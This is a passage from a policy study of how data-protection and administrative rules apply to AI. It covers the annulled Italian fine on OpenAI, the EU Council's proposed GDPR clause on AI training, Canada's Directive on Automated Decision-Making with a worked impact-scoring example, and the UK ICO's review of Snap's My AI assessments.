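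On 2 November 2024, the Garante issued its final order, which fined OpenAI €15 million and required it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (ADVANT Nctm, 2026) lists the alleged violations: no lawful basis for training, a poor privacy policy, no age verification, failure to report the March 2023 data breach and failure to run a campaign the Garante had ordered earlier. The list did not include accuracy or erasure, so the order would not have settled either issue even if the court had upheld it.

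The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's order in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court relied on only one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which concerned the GDPR's "one-stop shop". Under this rule, a company with its main European establishment in one member state answers to that state's authority for processing that crosses borders. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish Data Protection Commission confirmed on 15 February 2024 that it counted as an EU establishment, nearly nine months before the Garante issued its order.

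The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before February 2024, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Dublin. The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that pending cases move to the new lead authority if a company establishes itself in the EU before a final decision. The court reasoned that under the Garante's approach, nobody could tell which authority was competent without first deciding what sort of breach had taken place. But it found the question new and difficult enough to make the parties share the costs.

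The judgment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for its training. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. The Cross-Border Data Forum points out that no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026. However, an official at one of them had said after the Italian fine that its decision was ready.

The duty of accuracy has therefore held up worst of the four. The authorities agree that it covers false statements about people, and the provider is plainly the one who must comply, but OpenAI has said it cannot make the correction the law describes. The nearest verdict is *held by reinterpretation*, because the Garante decided to accept erasure instead of correction. Erasure is an odd remedy for an invented fact, since there may be no source to erase, and a model with less information about Holmen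 would be no less likely to invent something about him.

### What changed without a fine

The Cross-Border Data Forum also makes a case for viewing the regulators more favorably. Within weeks of the Italian suspension, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced age checks. These changes were conditions for returning to a large market, so the suspension almost certainly caused them.

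In June 2024, after talks with the Irish authority, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts in Europe. The pause lasted almost a year, during which the authority requested what became Opinion 28/2024. When Meta resumed in May 2025, it gave people clearer notice and a better way to object, removed some identifying details from the data and filtered the model's output. The authority went further against X in August 2024, asking the High Court in Dublin to stop the company from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. X gave up the practice permanently, and the case ended in September without a fine.

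So the lack of fines is a poor measure of what the GDPR achieved. But the notices, opt-outs and filters all work before training or after the model has produced an answer. None of the companies committed to finding a fact inside a finished model and correcting it.

Settlements of this kind also leave other companies unsure what the law requires, because they produce no ruling. The Cross-Border Data Forum thinks the 2023 investigations helped persuade OpenAI to establish itself in Europe, which later caused the Garante to lose its fine.

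### The Council's clause on AI

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus also proposes a new GDPR article, 88c, on the use of personal data for AI. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* describes a provision that would recognise developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest, subject to necessity and the balancing test. Developers would have to limit the data they use, be open about it and give everyone an unconditional right to object. A company can override the ordinary right to object if its grounds are compelling enough.

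EU governments at first rejected the article in a draft of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Industry groups then complained in a *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the Council had moved the point into a recital, the explanatory part of a law. They said this would give businesses too little certainty and that authorities in different countries might interpret it differently. Ireland, which held the Council presidency, restored the clause as Article 88bis on 3 September. Its draft left out the Commission's safeguards on children, data minimisation, transparency and the right to object, according to ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's teaching unions. A later draft restored a right to object, but only the ordinary one.

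Member states' ambassadors approved the result on 21 October. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the text allows a company to process personal data without consent when developing or operating an AI system or model, on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6. The balancing test still applies because it is part of that basis. Safeguards and the ordinary right to object apply to processing for AI on any lawful basis.

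The Council would create the exception for sensitive data that current law lacks. It would cover only data whose presence in a training set is incidental and residual, and companies could not collect such data on purpose. A company that found sensitive data would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This alternative to deletion would write into the GDPR, for sensitive data, the substitute for erasure that the CNIL had already accepted in guidance.

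noyb's *AI* (2026), which appeared two days after the vote, calls the clause a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Its main objection is breadth. The clause covers operation as well as training, and noyb expects companies to invoke it for any project with an AI component, using decades-old messages or data about people who were never their customers. It also says the safeguards are empty, because the right to object and the duty to take protective measures would apply even if the clause did not mention them.

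noyb is right about the safeguards, but the same point weakens its claim that processing for AI would be lawful automatically. If the clause leaves existing law in place, it leaves the balancing test in place too. What could change is how authorities apply the test. A company that can point to an article on AI starts with an advantage, and the consumer group BEUC, which Dunkel (2026), in *GDPR Doesn't Need Weakening. It Needs Enforcing*, quotes, fears "a legal presumption" in favour of anything done for AI.

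The Council presents its text as a clarification. White quotes Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, who said the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". The argument for certainty has some force, because in three years the only fine for training without a lawful basis failed before any court had considered the question. Yet the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor had said in February that the Commission's version was "not necessary", since companies can already rely on legitimate interest, and that its vague wording would make the law less certain. Ströbele Romero reports that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected more generally to naming a particular technology in the GDPR, which names none so that legislators need not amend it for each new one.

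*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb counts Germany among the clause's supporters. Both accounts could be right, because the vote was on the whole package and Germany had asked in August for fewer safeguards on AI, including an exemption from correcting and erasing data where that would take "disproportionate effort".

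EU legislators are thus rewriting the ban on sensitive data because it did not work for language models, and they are also rewriting the lawful basis for training, although the old wording did work. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The Council's clause contains no rule on false statements about people. If it passed unchanged, Holmen would still have the right to a correction, and OpenAI would still have difficulty making one.

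## Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect on 1 April 2019. It sets conditions that federal departments must meet before they use software to make decisions about people or help officials make them. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration, and the Secretariat is its staff. Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, a study of this kind of legal instrument, traces the Canadian directive to a paper on AI in government that Michael Karlin, a member of the Secretariat's staff, published in 2017.

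A directive is an internal instruction. The Treasury Board approves departments' spending, so a department that ignores the directive can lose funding. The directive does not bind the firms that sell software to the government, and, as Mabkhout points out, members of the public cannot enforce it. Its duties fall on the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme concerned, so each system has a specific senior official who must answer for it.

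Canada has no general AI law alongside the directive. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026), the government's AI bill died when parliament dissolved before the 2025 election. A privacy bill introduced in June 2026 deliberately leaves AI out, though it contains some duties on automated decisions.

### Decisions that software assists

The directive applies to any system a department uses to make "an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client". An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a benefit or admitting a traveller to Canada. Its definition of such a system includes technology that "either assists or replaces" human judgment. The directive is therefore much broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions made solely by machine.

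The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, explains what the Directive means by "assists". The Directive covers a system that gives an officer a score, recommendation or summary during the decision process, even if the officer makes the final choice. Federal employees and job applicants also count as clients. The Directive does not cover software that only does arithmetic or applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18.

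The directive applies to simple rules and ordinary statistics as well as AI. Mabkhout criticises the current text for no longer defining AI and sending readers to another policy for the definition. That is inconvenient, but it makes little difference to what the directive covers.

American lawmakers used similar wording at about the same time but achieved less. A 2018 New York City law set up a task force on the city's automated decision systems, defined as algorithms that make decisions or assist in making them. The members could not agree on what this covered, since the definition literally included ordinary spreadsheets, and their November 2019 report made general recommendations without listing the systems in use. In Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 would have required large companies to assess high-risk systems that make or facilitate decisions affecting consumers,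 but it never left committee. Both efforts stalled before general-purpose language models arrived. Canada had an easier task because its directive covered only the government's own departments and relied on the concept of an administrative decision, which the departments' lawyers already used.

### The questionnaire and the four levels

Before a system goes into use, the department must complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result. (European data protection law also requires impact assessments for risky processing, but not their publication.) The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* instructs departments to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system they built.

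The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about the system's data count the most, at up to 55 points, and questions about its effects on people count for up to 52. The rest are about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, are about safeguards such as consultation, bias checks and audit trails.

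If the safeguards earn at least 80 percent of their 77 points, the department takes 15 percent off the risk score. Otherwise the risk score stands. The department then divides the result by 169 to get a percentage, which determines the impact level and the duties that go with it. In the 2023 version of the directive, the main differences between levels were these:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Staff training | Approval to operate |
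|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | Machine may decide | None | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | Machine may decide | Written documentation | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least two experts | A person must decide | Documentation and courses | Deputy head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must decide | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

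At every level, the department must consult its lawyers, test the data and the model for unintended bias, monitor results, and tell people how they can challenge a decision. From Level II upwards, it must also announce its use of the system wherever it offers the service, whether online, by post, by telephone or in person. For Level I systems, it need only publish a general explanation of common results, but at higher levels it must explain a refusal to the person refused.

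### Scoring an invented benefit

Suppose a department plans a heating benefit for poor households and wants software to read each claim and recommend whether to pay it. The team answers the risk questions and gets these scores:

| Risk area | Maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 55 | 31 |
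| Total | 169 | 93 |

The total of 93 is 55 percent of 169, which makes this a Level III system. To get the deduction, the team needs 80 percent of the 77 safeguard points, or 61.6. With 61 points, the system stays at Level III. One more point cuts the risk score by 15 percent to 79.05, which is 47 percent of 169, and moves the system to Level II.

That one point changes the safeguards for a family claiming the benefit. At Level III, a person must make the final decision, two experts must review the system, and the head of the department must approve it. At Level II, the software may refuse the claim on its own once one expert has reviewed the system. Any scheme with thresholds has cases like this, but they are fairly common here because the deduction lowers the level of every system with a risk score between 51 and about 58 percent.

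The department also assesses its own system, although outside experts review it at Level II and above. Draft changes to the directive from 2024 would also have them review the completed questionnaire.

The questionnaire suits this invented system well because the team knows which decision the software supports, who will claim the benefit and what data it will use. It is less suitable if the team rents a general-purpose language model to do the same job, because the team still knows the decision and the claimants but may not know how the model's developer chose the training data or whether it tested for a particular bias.

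A team that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a protection it cannot confirm, but for risks it means that ignorance makes a system look safer. If the heating benefit team lost ten risk points because it could not answer questions about a rented model, its score would fall from 93 to 83, which is 49 percent of the maximum, and the system would move to Level II without any added safeguards. Departments must be ready to show evidence for their answers, which might discourage teams from claiming ignorance too readily, but a team that really does not know would be following the instructions.

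### One assistant over a working day

The heating benefit software is used for only one task. Suppose the department also gives all its staff a general assistant, a chat window connected to a rented language model. The department bought the assistant for research and drafting, so nobody has completed an assessment for it.

Suppose an officer who handles heating claims asks the assistant for team meeting ideas and a summary of a news article about fuel prices. Neither use is covered, because the scope guide excludes brainstorming, drafting documents and summarising unclassified news for colleagues. Later that day, the officer pastes in a claimant's file and asks for half a page on the household's income and members. This use is covered, because the guide lists summaries of client information that officers use to determine eligibility. Asking the assistant whether the claimant seems to qualify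 is also covered, because the guide includes chatbots that officers use to recommend a course of action.

An officer might ask an AI assistant to write a refusal letter. The directive normally excludes drafting, so the letter is probably excluded if the officer dictates the reasons and the assistant only tidies the grammar. But if the officer types "refuse, income too high" and lets the assistant find the supporting figures in the file, the assistant has arguably assessed the claimant.

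The officer used the same assistant under the same licence all day. Under the guide, a system is in production once it is in use and affects real clients, so the directive began to apply to the assistant at eleven o'clock. The department should have published an assessment before then.

It is unclear who would notice that the directive applies. The officer is best placed to notice, but may think of the summary as a reading aid. The assistant deputy minister is responsible but does not see the prompts. The claimant would learn about the AI assistant from the required notice, but the department will not post one if it does not know it has to. Technical staff may keep logs, but someone would have to read them with the directive in mind.

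The government's latest review of the directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed two changes that might help. Before a system goes into use, the responsible official would send the Secretariat a signed summary of how it meets the directive's requirements. Departments would also record complaints, unexpected effects and the occasions when staff overrode the system. The signed summary would be useful for a planned system like the heating benefit software, but an officer can paste a file into an assistant without anyone having planned for it. Records of overrides would not catch an assistant's bad summary of a file either. If the assistant leaves out a child and the officer refuses the claim on that basis, there is no override to record because the officer followed the summary.

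The directive does deal with systems that change. The guide requires departments to update their assessment when, for instance, they improve a system's analytical abilities or use it for a different service, but not for security patches or minor retraining. A new use of older software usually required someone to commission work, which provided a natural moment for a new assessment, but an officer can put a general assistant to a new use by typing a sentence. The provider may also replace the model with a better one, and the department may not know whether the change was minor.

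A department can avoid much of this by keeping client files out of the general assistant and offering a separate tool for summarising claims, with its own published assessment. The separate tool could run on the same model, since it would have one known use to assess. Telling staff not to paste client files into the general assistant would be easier, but it would depend on everyone remembering.

The directive's trigger still works. Its ordinary meaning covers language models, and the guide confirms this by listing generative AI among the technologies covered. The trigger also covers the summaries that are hard to place under Article 22. But the directive depends on a department knowing how its staff use a tool, and general-purpose models have made that much harder.

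### Keeping a copy of the software

Early versions of the directive depended on departments being able to possess the software they used. The 2021 version required a department using proprietary software to ensure that all released versions were "delivered to, and safeguarded by, the department" (Government of Canada, 2021). The 2023 version kept this wording and the government's right to access and test the software for an audit, investigation or court case.

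Such a duty makes sense because if the department refuses a family's claim and the family challenges the refusal a year later, someone may need to run the same version of the software on the same file. The department can do this easily with a program on its own computers, since it keeps the old version when it installs a new one.

A department that rents a closed model over the internet cannot do this, because it never receives the model. The provider is unlikely to hand over its most valuable property, and the directive does not bind the provider. Read literally, the clause therefore ruled out closed rented models for any decision the directive covers. The right to test is easier to secure, because a department can send trial cases to a rented model, but only while the provider keeps that version running. A contract could require the provider to keep old versions available for some years,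 which would serve much of the clause's purpose but would not satisfy its wording.

The department could instead use a model with publicly downloadable weights and keep a copy of each version. Or, according to the scope guide, it could apply to the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board for an exception, explaining in writing why it cannot comply.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a November draft, proposed that departments, instead of having proprietary software "delivered", be responsible for "obtaining and safeguarding all released versions of software components". According to the fourth review, the change was meant to extend the duty to software the government writes itself. A department using a rented service still could not safeguard versions it never had. General-purpose models were not among the seven topics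 the review set out to address.

The text adopted in 2025 seems to have kept the new "obtaining and safeguarding" clause, which was 6.2.5 in the draft. Mabkhout cites the clauses that immediately followed it, on the government's rights of access and testing, as 6.2.6.1 and 6.2.6.2, the same numbers they had in the draft. If the clause was adopted as drafted, this duty was *rewritten* but not repaired. It broke because a department renting a closed model cannot do what it demands.

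Another change in 2025 made the problem worse. The 2023 text required departments to check that the data "collected for, and used by" a system were relevant, accurate and up to date. A department using a rented model could reasonably have taken this to mean only the claim files it fed in. According to Mabkhout, the 2025 text applies the check to the system's training data as well as the data that staff enter.

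This duty is an improvement for a model that the department trains on its own past claims. An old file with the wrong income in it can lead the model to make errors, and the department can correct the file. But a general-purpose model is trained on a large part of the public web, which contains millions of statements that are out of date or false. Its developer could not confirm that they are all accurate, and the department usually cannot see them. Canada added this duty six years after the directive took effect, well after language models had become common, even though nobody can perform it for a general-purpose model.

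The duty to test for bias has held up better. A department can take a hundred real claims, change only the claimants' names or the languages they wrote in, and see whether the model's summaries or recommendations change. The department doesn't need access to the training data or the weights to do this, but it should repeat the test when the provider changes the model.

### Thirty-two assessments and 409 systems

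Mabkhout counted 32 published assessments on the government's website in 2026, seven years after the directive took effect. The government's first public register of AI systems, released in November 2025, lists more than 400. Mabkhout sees this gap as a sign that the directive has had limited effect so far, but acknowledges that the directive does not cover every system on the register.

The fullest analysis of the register is *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026). It counts what each of the register's 409 entries, from 42 federal organisations, disclosed about users, status, supplier and use of personal information. It also sorts the written descriptions using an existing framework for studying public-sector algorithms, which covers how a system affects officials' discretion, fits into office procedures and expresses uncertainty. One author did the first round of sorting,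 and all four settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often separate readers would have agreed, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretation.

Eighty-six percent of the systems were for internal use. About 39 percent were in production, and 44 percent were still in development. The abilities departments reported most often were language processing, large language models and generative AI. Outside vendors had developed 38 percent of the systems, including 46 from Microsoft.

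Dividing the 32 published assessments by the 409 systems on the register does not give a compliance rate. Departments need an assessment only before a system goes into production, and about 160 of the registered systems had reached that stage. Some of those play no part in decisions about people. The register also includes organisations that the directive does not cover, such as the Canada Revenue Agency, and some published assessments may concern simple rule-based software that would not appear on an AI register.

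About 21 percent of the register's entries, or 88 systems, use personal information, and about 100 more do not specify their data. A system that helps decide an individual's claim will nearly always use personal information, though many systems that use it make no such decision. The number of systems that should have an assessment could therefore be well above 32, but this cannot be confirmed from the register.

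Das and colleagues studied what departments wrote about their systems, and they acknowledge that they could not see undocumented systems, informal workarounds or everyday practice. An officer who pasted a claimant's file into an assistant would not show up in their data. The register might well list the assistant as a tool for drafting and research, which would accurately describe most of its use but not this one.

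The government's scope guide offers a reply to complaints about low coverage. According to the guide, the directive covers only AI involved in administrative decisions, but rules on security, privacy and information management still apply to other AI in the public service. An official could add that most registered systems affect nobody's rights, since 86 percent are in internal use, and may well be right. A tool that transcribes meetings or finds duplicate documents does not need two outside experts and the approval of a deputy head.

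But "internal" describes who operates a tool, while the directive focuses on the people affected by the tool's output. One system on the register highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire temporary foreign workers. Only officials use it, but it helps them decide whether a business may bring in a worker, so it would almost certainly be in scope under the scope guide. The heating benefit officer's assistant would be internal in the same sense.

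According to Das and colleagues, many of the internal chatbots and other general tools on the register are also certified to handle information that the government classes as moderately sensitive. This is good for security, but it removes an obvious barrier to pasting in a client's file. The register fields that Das and colleagues describe include a system's users, abilities, data sources and developer, but none of these shows whether officials rely on the system when deciding claims.

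## Data protection impact assessment: Snapchat's My AI

Canada's questionnaire applies only when software helps to decide something about a client. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, whether or not it decides anything about them. Processing covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data, including collecting, storing and sharing it.

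The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applied this article to My AI, a chatbot that the messaging app Snapchat launched in 2023. The investigation took about a year. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes what Snapchat's developer, Snap, wrote in five successive assessments.

### What Article 35 requires

The UK version of the article, in *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, lists three kinds of processing that always need an assessment. The first is extensive automated profiling that leads to significant decisions about people. The other two, which don't have to involve a decision, are large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records and large-scale monitoring of public places.

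For anything else, the controller must judge whether a high risk is likely. The ICO's *When do we need to do a DPIA* describes this as looking for warning signs, because the controller measures the risk in the assessment itself. Under that guidance, a controller using AI needs an assessment if one other sign is present, such as sensitive data or vulnerable people. Offering an online service directly to children is enough by itself.

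The controller must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. It must also review the processing when the risk changes.

Article 36 requires a company to consult the regulator before it starts processing the data if its assessment indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller". The wording is awkward, but the ICO applies it to the risk that remains after the company's safeguards. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice.

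### A chatbot launched within two months

Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023 and launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February. The first assessment was dated 24 February.

My AI runs on OpenAI's technology. When a user asks where to find the best Mexican food in town, Snap sends OpenAI the question, some of the user's earlier messages, an indication of whether the user is under 18, the user's city (if Snapchat has access to their location) and Snap's instructions on how to reply. Snap checks the answer against a list of terms before showing it. If Snap's software detects that the user may want to buy something, Snap also sends the question to Microsoft, which supplies an advertisement to include in the reply.

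In March, Snap asked the ICO for a meeting, which took place on 20 April, the day after Snap opened My AI to all its UK users. The ICO then asked to see the assessment, but Snap declined, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating. After a formal demand on 19 May, Snap handed over four versions, two of which it had written since the general launch.

On 6 October the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice proposing to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it produced an assessment the regulator accepted. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK that May, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). City AM's *Worrying failure* quotes the commissioner, John Edwards, as saying the provisional findings suggested that Snap had failed to identify and assess the privacy risks "to children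 and other users" before launch.

### What the ICO found missing

Snap sent the ICO a fifth version on 22 November. These were the main differences:

| Required content | First four versions, in the ICO's provisional view | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the processing | Little on how Snap used chats for advertising or how long it kept them | Each step by Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, with storage periods and user numbers |
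| Necessity and proportionality | Nothing on how a generative chatbot differs from a search engine | A discussion of whether people reveal more to a chatbot |
| Risks | One-word ratings without reasons; no assessment of advertising to teenagers | Reasons for the ratings of seven general risks, and a separate study of risks to teenagers |
| Measures | No extra protection for teenagers; unexplained references to company policies | Specific protections for teenagers, and alternatives that Snap had rejected |

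Between 1 March and 18 April 2023, when only subscribers had My AI, about 35.5 percent of its daily users were aged 13 to 17. Snap had written in the early versions of its assessment that the general risks would be "compounded" for this group, but the ICO found no additional measures for teenagers in the two versions that preceded the launches.

The technology's novelty mattered because people may tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search box. An internal Snap document described My AI as an "AI best friend". The ICO cited Snap's log of problems with the chatbot's replies as evidence that Snap was processing data about users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Snap had relied on an on-screen warning against sharing sensitive information, then removed the warning without explaining why in its assessments.

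In all four early versions, Snap also recorded the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it as accepted. On its face, this meant that Snap should have consulted the ICO before launch. A senior executive said in a signed statement that Snap had judged the risk to be medium, and that someone had recorded it wrongly in the first version. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the next three. The ICO remarked that this seemed inconsistent with a process Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous", but accepted the explanation and found no breach of Article 36.

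The explanation may well be true, but it is not very reassuring. If nobody noticed that the document was wrong about its largest risk, the people who launched My AI were probably not relying on the document much.

### Why the case ended without an order

The ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024. It concluded that Snap's assessment had complied with Article 35 since 22 November 2023, so the ICO had no grounds to order a better one.

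The ICO's finding was about how thoroughly Snap had assessed the risks, and it did not endorse Snap's conclusions. For example, Snap had concluded that users were "likely if anything to be more tentative" with My AI than with older services. The ICO took no view on whether this was right, but counted it as evidence that Snap had considered the question. It also did not examine whether Snap had a lawful basis for using the data.

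This restraint has some logic. The ICO cited a 2019 High Court judgment that requires a controller to exercise "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". A controller fails this test if its approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking, so a regulator can reject a careless assessment without having to redo those that were done with care.

The timing is harder to defend. Article 35 requires the assessment before processing starts, and the version that satisfied the ICO came almost nine months after launch. The ICO had provisionally found that Snap broke the law by launching without an adequate assessment, but it never made that finding final. Slaughter and May's *Insights from the ICO's Snap decision on GenAI enforcement* attributes the outcome to a "pro-innovation regulator" that collaborated with the company. Another firm could also conclude that it can launch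 with a thin assessment and write a proper one if the regulator objects. The ICO seems to have seen this danger, because its statement on closing the case, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), told companies to deal with the risks before bringing products to market.

### Why a rule about decisions would have missed My AI

A teenager who confides in My AI may get bad advice, reveal something private or come to depend on it. None of these harms requires a decision about the teenager, and My AI did not refuse anyone a loan, a job or a benefit. Article 22 would therefore have given the ICO little basis for action.

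Choosing an advertisement could count as a decision, and the ICO's guidance says that decisions with little impact on most people can significantly affect children. But this argument would cover only the advertisements, and the ICO was mostly worried about the conversations.

Article 35 depends on the processing of personal data, so Snap's duty to carry out an assessment did not vary with what people asked My AI. Snap knew before launch that it would be processing personal data, because it would receive and store messages from identifiable users whatever they wrote about. It also knew that some of those users would be children. By contrast, the Canadian officer's assistant came under the directive only when the officer pasted in a claimant's file, and nobody may have noticed.

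The ICO reached this result by applying Article 35 as written. The article expressly mentions "new technologies", and a chatbot for teenagers is a fairly ordinary example of one. Article 35 has *held*, although it requires less of a company than its wording might suggest.

### Describing purposes that users choose

A user might ask My AI for a recipe, help with algebra or advice about a panic attack. Snap could not list every use in advance, and the ICO did not expect it to. In the fifth version of the assessment, Snap gave four purposes of its own: providing a personalised chatbot, improving the service, showing advertisements related to the conversation, and keeping the service safe and secure.

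This reading of the duty is legitimate, because the GDPR concerns the controller's purposes for processing data, and users have their own reasons for chatting. But it weakens the next step, in which Snap had to show that its processing was proportionate to its purposes, because almost anything a chatbot remembers about someone could help to provide "a personalised My AI experience". CNIL's approach to purpose limitation has a similar weakness.

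The section on risks makes up for some of this. In it, Snap considered several uses it could foresee, such as teenagers relying on My AI for emotional support or getting it to do their homework, and users discussing friends who had never agreed to take part. A company that knows its audience can predict uses reasonably well, but the developer of a model that thousands of companies will build on knows much less about how it will be used.

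### Assessing a model that somebody else built

Snap knew what it sent to OpenAI and what came back, and it could limit by contract how long OpenAI kept the messages. The fifth version of the assessment covered these facts about data in detail.

The passages the ICO quotes give much less detail about the model itself. Snap wrote that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT through years of intensive research, and that Snap had waited for version 3.5 because it then saw "a reasonable prospect" of the technology working well for users. That may be a fair reason to choose a supplier, but it gives little indication of how the model would answer a distressed fourteen-year-old, and the ICO raised no objection.

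A deployer can learn some of this by testing the chatbot before launch and reviewing its mistakes afterwards, as Snap did with its log. The first of the seven risks in Snap's assessment was that My AI might give biased, harmful or misleading responses. Snap could filter these responses and warn users about them, but removing the cause was up to OpenAI.

The duty to review also assumes that the controller knows when the risk has changed. Snap would know that it had added voice messages, which it did between the fourth and fifth versions, but, like a Canadian department, it might not know how much a change to the rented model affected the risk.

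### Whether the product changed

Most of the changes were to the assessment itself. Snap gave the ICO a much longer and better-reasoned document, but some of the protections it described were already in place. When the preliminary notice came out, The Stack reported that Snap was already citing replies that took account of a user's age group and a feature that showed parents whether their teenagers had used My AI in the past week. The fifth version of the assessment later included both among its measures for teenagers.

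In December 2023 Snap introduced a new notice for first-time users of My AI, which it relied on to discourage them from sharing sensitive information. By February 2024 parents could also switch the chatbot off on a teenager's account. The investigation almost certainly led to the new notice, since the ICO had complained about the old one. The timing suggests it also led to the parental control, but that is less clear.

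The ratings depend heavily on the company's own opinion of its safeguards. Snap first rated the risk that teenagers would not understand what happened to their data as high, then changed the rating to low after counting its notices and other measures. The ICO checked that Snap had given reasons for this. The decision contains no evidence of whether teenagers understood the notice or told My AI less after reading it.

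The paperwork still had some value. The ICO would otherwise have had to reconstruct how My AI worked, and it spotted the missing warning by comparing the document with the app. But the evidence that Article 35 made the chatbot safer for teenagers is weak.

### Later cases against chatbots

The ICO let Snap's account of its advertising stand without deciding whether the advertising was lawful, but a court in Cologne has since ruled on the question. *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the court had barred Snap from using My AI chats to target advertising, under the EU GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data. According to de lege data's *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026), the ruling's principle covers even sensitive data that users volunteer to a chatbot.

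On 17 November Belgium's data protection authority (APD) ordered the company behind an unnamed app, which lets people create their own chatbots, to change how it trains its models. According to *L'APD ordonne à une application «Chatbot» de se conformer au RGPD*, the company could rely on legitimate interest to train on ordinary conversations, but needed explicit consent for sensitive ones. The company has four months to comply, after which it faces penalties of up to €2,000 a day.

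Neither case was a regulator's review of an impact assessment, so they can't confirm that Article 35 works. They do support the point about triggers, since in both cases a chatbot's use of data was enough for the law to apply, and no one had to identify a decision. They also suggest that a ruling on whether a practice is lawful can force a change that a review of the assessment leaves up to the company.

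*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a voluntary scheme in which the commission's staff try to influence new products by discussing them with companies before launch. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that the commission dealt with about 180 AI products and services this way between 2021 and 2025. Earlier contact would have helped in Snap's case, where the first meeting came a day too late to affect the general launch, but a company can decline to take part.

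The Data Protection Commission expects more cases involving agents, according to Woollacott's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (2026). On 4 December 2026, the commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that it had been in contact with several global companies in recent weeks about agents and the training of related models.

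Article 35 should apply to agents as clearly as it applied to My AI, since an agent that reads someone's email processes personal data. Describing the processing beforehand will be harder. Snap could trace a message from the user to OpenAI and back because every message took one of a few routes. An agent asked to organise a birthday party might search the user's inbox, find a friend's message about an illness and mention it to a restaurant. Its provider could list the accounts and tools the agent can use and require the user's approval before it sends anything, but could not set out the steps in advance as Snap did.

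## Model cards and datasheets

Snap could describe in detail the data it sent to OpenAI, but it could say little about the model. A firm that builds on someone else's model depends on the developer for that information. In 2018, two overlapping groups of researchers, many of them at Google or Microsoft, proposed standard documents for passing it on, a model card for a finished model and a datasheet for the data behind it. No law required developers to produce either one.

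### A one-page card for a smile detector

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with every model they release. The card has nine parts: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are things that might change how well the model works, such as the camera, the lighting, or the sex or age of the person in a photograph.

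The middle parts of the card depend on the intended use. Once a developer has stated what the model is for, it can work out which groups of people matter and which errors would hurt them. It then reports those errors separately for each group, and for combinations such as older women, because a single average can hide large differences between them. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites a test of three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were almost perfect for lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33 percent for darker-skinned women.

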